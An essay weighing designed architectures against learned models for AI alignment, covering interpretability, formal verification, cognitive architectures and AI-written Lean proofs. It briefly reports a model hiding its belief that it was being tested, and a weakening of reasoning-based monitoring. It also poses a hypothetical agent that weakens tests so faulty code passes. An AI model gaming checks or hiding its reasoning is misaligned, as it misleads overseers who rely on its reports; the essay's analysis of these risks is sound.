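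## Proposals to rest alignment on a designed architecture

Newell and Lenat wanted a designed architecture that would produce intelligence. Researchers who still favour one despite these limits mostly accept that training can do that, and want the design to help with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. If a system's goals and reasoning are in parts that people can read, someone can check them before the system acts.

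### How much of a neural network people can explain

The appeal of this idea depends partly on how well people can explain ordinary neural networks. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain them fully, by dividing each network into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now favoured work likely to help with safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

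Researchers can fail to fully explain even tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that researchers at the Alignment Research Center think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters as completely, but failed. People can still know a good deal about a network without fully understanding it.

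Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons when they run short of space, but Cammarata, who helped find the standard evidence for this, now thinks it was misread. That evidence includes a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) had one main job, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

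Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If it holds up, the parts of a neural network are far more readable than most people thought. But someone who knows what each neuron responds to still has to work out what billions of connections do together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study of a single-layer network, describes one obstacle. A network sends information between its components through a narrow shared channel, so two components that never act together can appear to have a strong connection.

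Another approach is to translate a network's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn a list of internal numbers into a description, and another to recover the numbers from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so auditors have to confirm its findings by other means. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses such tools in its monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

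### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy founded, proposed a designed alternative in *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023). The proposal aims for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). People should be able to tell in advance what such a system can and cannot do, even if nobody knows how to give it the right values.

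The plan was to build systems that solve problems roughly as people do, instead of one large network that does everything. The company's page on *Cognitive Emulation* recommends building AI from components, using language models sparingly and training each for a specific, predictable task. People would combine the components into workflows, starting with simple ones.

The safety claim assumes that people who know the limits of each component also know the limits of the whole, which is not generally true. In the computer-order example, three harmless rules together produced an endless loop. Small failures in the components also add up, as they do in Cyc's long arguments.

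Conjecture withheld most of the plan's technical details because other companies were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible. This left outsiders with little basis for judging the plan. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that they would have to trust that the system was safe, just as they do with neural networks. Cycorp's secrecy also made its work hard for outsiders to judge, though Conjecture had a better reason for secrecy. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

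### World model, specification and verifier

A different proposal allows the AI to remain unreadable but requires it to prove that its output is safe. David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues set this out in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification, assuming that the world model is correct. This is a form of formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification.

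Suppose a neural network controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the specification is that the level must never exceed 90 litres. In the world model, the level rises by at most 10 litres a minute and cannot rise while the valve is shut. Suppose also that the tank starts with less than 80 litres, and that at the start of each minute the network shuts the valve if the level is above 70. The level then never passes 80:

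- If a minute starts at 70 litres or less, it ends at 80 or less.
- If a minute starts between 70 and 80 litres, the valve is shut and the level does not rise.

If the level starts at or below 80 litres, it therefore never rises above 80, however long the system runs. Engineers call this kind of boundary a barrier. The verifier only has to check a single one-minute step from every level up to 80. It does not matter how anyone found the number 80 or how the network learned to control the valve. But the verifier needs proof that the network shuts the valve at every level above 70, which is easy to get when the network has one input and much harder when it has thousands.

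The tank can overflow even if the proof is correct. For example, if the real valve leaks one litre a minute when shut, a tank at 80 litres passes 90 in eleven minutes. The specification may also omit a requirement. A controller that never opens the valve satisfies the specification but leaves everyone without water. Both gaps resemble the missing fact behind Cyc's mistake about the melted statue.

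The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. Its programme director, Ammann, acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Another safeguard is to check observations against the world model while the system runs. In the tank example, a level that rises while the valve is shut would set off an alarm.

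Formal verification has worked on real equipment. In a DARPA programme, verified components such as the small operating system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. However, the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with system size. Ammann hopes AI can do most of that work. For instance, where nobody can write a barrier by hand, engineers can train a neural network to act as one and then check it, which takes far less computation than finding it.

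### What changed at ARIA

ARIA has put £59 million into the programme, which began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show AI controlling physical systems, such as a power grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

By late 2026 much of that plan had changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. General models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills, and Dalrymple had expected to reject all the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to its mathematical toolkit.

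The agency also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

The cancelled machine learning work fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since general models overtook a specialised effort before it began. The other changes matter more for alignment. A gatekeeper would have limited what powerful AI systems can do. A firewall proven secure protects other systems from attacks, including attacks by AI, but it does not make the attacking AI safer. A verified container for AI agents comes closer to the original goal. In his thesis, updated in May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has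 become less likely and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

### Fixed objectives, explicit goals and written memories

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed an architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the system searches for the actions predicted to minimize a cost function. Designers fix part of this function, and the system learns the rest. LeCun argues that if designers build safety rules into the fixed part, the system can choose only plans that satisfy them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop world models at a new company.

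The world model makes its predictions in numbers whose meaning comes from training. To apply a rule like "do not injure anyone", the system needs a detector that recognises an injury in those numbers, and designers would probably have to train the detector on examples. This is the same problem as connecting the word "cup" to a cup, with more at stake. Searching for the plan with the lowest penalty can make matters worse, because a plan that causes harm the detector misses also gets a low penalty.

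Goertzel argues that Hyperon's explicit goals, open code and decentralised control would make it easier to keep AI beneficial. People can read the goals and rules in Hyperon's graph, but other programs can rewrite them. Eurisko's rule H59 also showed that a readable rule can undermine the purpose of its own system. In Goertzel's HyperClaw proposal, language models do much of the system's work, so the goals in the graph control behaviour only as far as the models follow them.

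Language-model agents are by far the most widely used of these designs. Developers put software around a language model to give it a memory, tools and a control loop. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares ten older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. It finds that developers have rebuilt large parts of the old designs for memory, recovering from failure and using skills, often without borrowing directly from them. One system, KnowNo, has a fixed trigger for asking for help when it is uncertain. The review found no system that stays committed to a plan, has rules for reconsidering it and can change methods along the way. This combination might keep an agent from drifting from its goal, but the review does not assume that old mechanisms would improve modern agents.

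The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents that keep their goals, memories and plans in ordinary language are safer than many other kinds of AI, because people can read and change what is stored. The argument depends on whether the text determines what the agent does, and recent models make that less certain. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

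The five proposals divide the work between design and training as follows.

| Proposal | What people design | What training supplies | What the safety claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | Components, their tasks and their connections | Language models for specific tasks | The limits of the parts also hold for the whole |
| Safeguarded AI | Modelling language, specifications and proof checker | AI that finds proofs, and some of the barriers | The world model and specification leave out nothing important |
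| LeCun's architecture | Modules and fixed costs | Perception, world model and the remaining costs | The fixed costs recognise harm in learned predictions |
| Hyperon | Graph, programming language, reasoning methods and initial goals | Language models and other neural networks | The written goals stay in control |
| Language-model agents | Memory, control loop and permissions | The language model | The written plans and reasoning match what determines the actions |

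### Old costs in the new designs

People still have to supply knowledge for some of these systems. For a project on pharmaceutical supply chains in ARIA's programme, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of these supply chains. Lucid's staff had to do much the same for each of Cyc's clients. If every industry needs its own interviews and models, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck returns in the world model. Builders of language-model agents mostly avoid it, because the model already contains the knowledge and they only write instructions. LeCun's design also avoids it, except that people must specify its fixed cost functions, which may be the hardest part to get right.

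Specifications also require decisions that no expert can make alone. Ammann's example is a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Somebody has to choose the number and decide what counts as harm, and the people affected may disagree, so ARIA also funds research on how groups can settle such questions.

Another old problem is the amount of computation that reasoning takes. Ammann wants one mathematical language that is expressive enough to describe many kinds of system, including those with random events, continuous motion and neural components, and structured enough for efficient reasoning. Levesque and Brachman showed why these aims conflict, and OpenCog's builders found it hard to fit very different methods into one format. Neural barriers may help because AI does the computationally intensive search and the verifier only checks the result. But the search may fail,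 and an agent that has to act within a second cannot wait for a proof. Such an agent needs a simpler backup controller that engineers have already verified.

Learning can also invalidate what people have checked. Suppose further training changes the tank controller so that it shuts the valve only above 75 litres. The level can now reach 85, so the proof that it never passes 80 fails. The tank is still safe, but someone has to find the new barrier at 85 and prove that the level never passes it. Automated tools could do this quickly for a tank. If a system keeps learning, as Sutton and LeCun both want, its developers would have to redo the proof after every update that affects it, or limit what the system may learn.

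The parts must also work together. ARIA wants companies and regulators to be able to exchange verified components, but a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use. Developers of language-model agents can connect components more easily because a language model can read and write almost any format, but this also makes it harder to predict what one component might do with another's output.

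### Verifying models of cognition

Readable rules ought to be easier to verify than a neural network. In November 2026, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues took a small step towards verifying them in both ACT-R and Soar. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, they wrote three small models in each architecture and translated them by hand for nuXmv, a model checker, which is a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a system can reach.

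Their simplest model eats when it is hungry, drinks when it is thirsty, and eats first if it is both. It has only four states, and it is easy to see that it stops after at most two actions. The second model uses a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug to measure out a given amount of water. The jugs can hold 24 combinations of whole litres. The Soar version also remembers which combinations it has visited, and that record can take 2²⁴, or about 17 million, forms. A computer can handle that many, but the possibilities grow fast when a model has a memory. The ACT-R version can get into loops, which is the kind of fault a model checker should catch.

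The third model performs the task about the hippie in the park. Ganeriwala and colleagues left ACT-R's activation equations out of the translation, although ACT-R's account of the fan effect depends on them. They also left out chunking, which is how Soar learns new rules. A proof about a Soar program's original rules would not cover the learned ones, so a verified program would have to stop learning or check each new rule.

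Ganeriwala and colleagues prepared the models for verification but did not run the automated checks. They found translating by hand tedious and error-prone, and they plan to write a compiler to do it. A translation error could mean proving something about a different program. Other research has gone further in some respects. They cite a project that automatically checked ACT-R models for deadlocks and timing problems, and a 2025 framework that translates Soar agents for nuXmv, including agents that learn from rewards. These tools can find real faults in particular models, but there is no broadly competent cognitive architecture for them to verify.

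### Which part does the thinking

The history of hand-built systems suggests a general argument against relying on a designed architecture for alignment:

1. Some parts of a system do most of the work of interpreting situations and choosing actions.
2. If people wrote those parts, the system will probably meet the limits that stopped Cyc and Soar from becoming broadly competent.
3. If the system learned those parts, people can read its design without learning what determines its behaviour.
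4. A designed architecture therefore either limits the system or fails to make its behaviour understandable.

An agent built on a language model might be asked to fix a bug in a program. Its written plan is to find the fault, correct it and run the tests, and its developers require approval before it deletes any file. Instead of correcting the fault, the language model could weaken the tests until the faulty program passes. The plan would look the same, and the approval rule would not apply because no file is deleted. People could therefore read every part that the developers designed and still not see that the model had decided to weaken the tests.

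The argument overlooks that designed parts can limit the harm a system does even when they explain little about its reasoning. If the access controls work, an agent without a password for the payroll database cannot use it to change anyone's salary, whatever its language model is computing. This point helps Safeguarded AI most, because its safety claim does not require anyone to understand the AI that finds a proof. The argument does more to weaken the case for language-model agents and Hyperon, which depends on the written goals and reasoning being the ones that determine what the system does.

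### Simple verifiers, narrow systems and less capable AI

Supporters of verification reply that the readable part does not have to be as capable as the learned part, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. That difference is well established in mathematics and software. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. In the bug example, weakening the tests would not help the system if the program also had to come with a proof.

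The reply works only where people can write the specification. They can define "the level never exceeds 90 litres" exactly, but not "give this patient good advice", and many of the tasks people give to general AI systems are like the advice task. Ammann also lists as an open question how much the benefits of using AI for verification depend on the AI being aligned and reliable. An AI system that helps write the specification as well as the proof could introduce a mistake in the specification that no proof checker would catch.

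Another reply is that society may not need general systems for its most critical jobs. AT&T's PROSE configured telephone equipment using product knowledge that specialists could check, and a power grid controller does not need general knowledge either. Narrow systems like these avoid the worst of the old limits because people can describe the whole subject. Conjecture's plan to automate one workflow at a time also relies on each subject being small enough to describe. But much of the concern about alignment is about general systems already in use, and safe narrow systems do not reduce that risk unless people use them instead.

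Some supporters would accept less capable AI in exchange for stronger guarantees. This tradeoff is reasonable for an aircraft or a hospital, where regulators can require it of everyone. It is much harder to make for AI in general, because a company that accepts lower performance can lose customers to one that does not. ARIA's first plan depended partly on developers holding back high-risk AI, and the agency now says events have proved this assumption false. Another problem, raised in the response to Conjecture's proposal, is that if a new architecture proved powerful, other developers would probably copy it and might leave out whatever had made it safe.

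## Having learned models write the readable parts

Several of these proposals depend on AI taking over work that people did by hand for Cyc and Soar, such as writing rules, models of the world and proofs. That could remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and still leave a system that people can read. The best evidence that AI can do this work comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

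### Two very long proofs

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Someone first has to rewrite the proof in the program's language, including the steps that human readers find obvious. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that doing this by hand for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and produced 500,000 lines.

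In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

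Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded on a platform that splits the work into separate statements and maps how they depend on each other. A structure designed by people therefore helped a good deal, though it contained no mathematics.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians published the original proof in more than 500 articles, roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.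 The work exposed many small errors in the published record and 34 larger problems that needed a solution.

At the pace of the Kepler project, 43.1 million lines would take about 1,700 work-years, nearly as much labour as Cyc. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people. If all of them had worked on nothing else for those 24 days, they would have spent about three work-years, not counting earlier work on the agents. This comparison overstates the saving because machine-written proofs are repetitive, but the saving would still be large if only a tenth of the lines were necessary.

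Both projects started from arguments mathematicians had already written down. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result does show how easy it has become to translate such arguments into formal proofs.

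### What the proof checker guarantees

Lean's kernel checks each step, so nobody has to trust the agents. On the last day of the Fermat run, one agent approved a false lemma (an intermediate result) and another found a counterexample. If no agent had caught the error, they would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but the mistake could not have entered the finished proof.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that led Lean to accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean's list of that proof's assumptions revealed the problem because it included an extra one about the compiler. Anthropic's checks cover both problems. The real proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda,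 an independently written kernel without the July bug, also accepted it.

A correct proof still establishes only the theorem that someone typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem reads "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the author had excluded 0 but accidentally required a and b to be equal, the theorem would be far easier, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

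Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so people can check the statement quickly. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

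Even so, a person could read those lines in about 93 hours at a minute each. The kernel checks the rest of the 43.1 million lines.

### Jug puzzles in Soar

Some researchers have tried the same division of labour with cognitive architectures. *NL2GenSym* tested it on 100 puzzles about measuring water with jugs. In one, the goal is to measure exactly 1 litre using a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. Filling the small jug twice and pouring it into the large one until the large one is full leaves 1 litre in the small jug. A language model received each puzzle in English and had to write Soar rules that solved it. An attempt counted as a failure if the rules needed more than 500,000 decisions.

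| Who wrote the rules | All puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Average decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, using a basic method | 84% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after one example | 55% | 20% | 20,344 |
| Qwen Max, after one example | 66% | 47% | 20,670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with feedback | 86% | 77% | 14 |
| Qwen Max, with feedback | 91% | 87% | 16 |

The best possible average is about 8 decisions. Without an example, the models solved no puzzles. To provide feedback, Soar ran the rules, a language model read the record of the run and suggested corrections, and the model that wrote the rules tried again. Removing the suggested corrections lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points.

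The fall from 27,019 decisions to 14 is encouraging because the models wrote good shortcuts as well as working rules. Cyc's staff had to write such shortcuts by hand. But the models had a lot of help, since the loop started from the person's rules and the models could look up material from Soar's website that included rules for this kind of puzzle. They also wrote a new set of rules for each puzzle, so the scores do not show whether any set would work on other puzzles.

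### Translating between ACT-R and Soar

Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, asked ChatGPT to translate a simple counting model between the two architectures, six times in each direction. They report initial syntax error rates of 67 per cent from ACT-R to Soar and 72 per cent the other way. Experts then pointed out mistakes, such as conditions that referred to the wrong buffer, until the translation ran and counted correctly. This took an average of 2.5 rounds in one direction and 2.2 in the other. The paper also reports complete success after two rounds, which does not fit those averages. The study used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, which are far behind current models, so the error rates are weak evidence about what is possible now.

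ACT-R is meant to explain how people think, so an ACT-R program has to do more than count correctly. *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2023) found that ChatGPT could write correct short programs with an ACT-R library but made little use of ACT-R's modules and buffers. A program that counts without ACT-R's memory makes no prediction about how long a person would take. Running the program cannot reveal this fault, so someone has to compare its behavior with human data. To build human-like models, *NL2CA* (2025) instead uses a language model to turn people's written accounts of their experiences into production rules.

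### World models written as programs

The jug rules also contain a small world model, a readable program that predicts what each action will do. Under one rule, for example, filling a jug makes its contents equal to its capacity.

If a language model writes the program, a computer can test it by replaying recorded actions and comparing each prediction with what really happened. This is a weaker check than Lean's. Suppose the program has this rule for pouring jug A into jug B:

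`new amount in B = amount in B + amount in A`

The rule is right whenever all the water in A fits into B. If all the recorded pours were like that, the program would pass every test. In the 1-litre puzzle, however, the second pour would put 6 litres into a 5-litre jug and leave the small jug empty, so the program would be wrong at the step that solves the puzzle. The correct rule moves all the water in A or as much as B has room for, whichever is less.

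An agent playing with jugs can easily find this error by pouring more water. The missing cases for a power grid are much harder to collect, because they include failures that nobody wants to cause. Safeguarded AI has the same difficulty, since its proofs depend on the world model being right.

### Why common sense is harder to check

A theorem can be short even when its proof is millions of lines long, so people can check the statement and leave the proof to a computer. Most common-sense knowledge cannot be divided this way. The rule "a statue stops being a statue when someone melts it" is more like a definition than a step in a proof. There is no shorter statement to check instead, so with a million such rules, somebody has to decide whether each one is true.

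Computers can still help by looking for contradictions, although a false rule may not contradict anything in the knowledge base. Developers can write test questions, but these cover only the situations that someone thought of. Several language models can also review each rule. Agents caught many false statements this way during the Fermat run, but models with similar training may miss the same errors, and there is no kernel for common sense that would reject what they miss.

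Human review limits how much labor a language model can save. If a model wrote Cyc's 30 million assertions with almost no human effort and a person spent one minute approving each, the work would take 250 person-years instead of 2,000, but it would still grow with every assertion. To avoid that work, developers would have to accept assertions that no person has read.

### Reviewing a million rules

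Reading a million rules at one minute each would take 16,667 hours, or about eight person-years of 2,000 hours. A large company could afford that once. If half the rules changed every year, as XCON's did, the company would also need about four full-time reviewers from then on.

A minute per rule gives a reviewer only enough time to judge each rule by itself, and that would not have caught the endless loop in the computer-order program. Checking every pair of a million rules at a minute per pair would take about four million person-years. Software could rule out most pairs, but people would still have to judge many of the rest.

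Reviewers could read a random sample instead. Suppose 1 per cent of the rules are wrong. A sample of 1,000 takes about 17 hours to read and should contain around ten errors, enough to estimate roughly that the whole set contains 10,000. The other 9,990 would remain unidentified. That might be acceptable in a program that recommends films, but not in one that sets drug doses.

Machine-written rules may also be harder to read than those written by people. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the Fermat proof, the first fault Claude listed was "Not readable as mathematics". The published files have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements are exact copies of statements in other files. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Upgrading Lean and its mathematical library changed 26 per cent of the proof files, and 19 per cent needed individual repairs.

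The repetition doesn't make the theorem less certain, because the kernel checks every copy. But in a store of everyday rules, duplicates would be a serious problem, because a person who corrected a mistake in one of 300 copies would leave the other 299 in use. Better tools can remove some of the repetition. Hales mentions that pruning cut a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

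### Search costs and missing symbols

Matching a rule takes the same computation whoever wrote it, so the utility problem remains. Language models might reduce it by writing rules that take little computation to match, or shortcuts that avoid long searches, as they did for the jug puzzles. But those puzzles have few possible actions and a clear goal, and a shortcut for everyday reasoning would have to work in far more varied situations.

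Even checking finished work can take a lot of computing. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and Anthropic lent him a larger one. A full build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. This hardly matters for a proof that people check once, but it would seriously limit an agent whose rules change every hour.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) gives two reasons why production systems lost popularity: they need many rules written in advance, and they work only in areas that logical statements can describe. Language models can now write the rules, but a program with a thousand rules about cups still needs a learned system to detect a cup.

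### Was labour or the format the main obstacle?

On a hopeful reading, hand-built systems failed mainly because people wrote rules too slowly, and AI has now removed that limit. Developers could write short specifications and good tests while language models write everything else. The finished rules would stay fixed until someone changed them, so people could test them, prove things about them and find the cause of a mistake. People could trust the rules without understanding the model that wrote them, just as they can trust the Fermat proof without understanding Claude.

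Sceptics can reply that the format was the problem. A language model that can write a million rules about daily life can also answer questions about daily life directly, and it can handle exceptions it never wrote down. If the rules give worse answers than the model, people will use the model and the rules will matter little. If users let the model override the rules whenever they fail, the decisions that most need an explanation will come from the model, which nobody can read.

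The evidence supports the hopeful reading for mathematics and other subjects with a short specification and an automatic check. An experiment could help show whether it also holds for common sense. Researchers could have a language model write rules for household tasks, let it improve them for a fixed time, and then compare the rules alone with the model on new tasks. If the rules performed nearly as well as the model and kept improving as it added more, labour was probably the main obstacle. If they levelled off far below the model despite almost unlimited labour, the main obstacle was probably the format.
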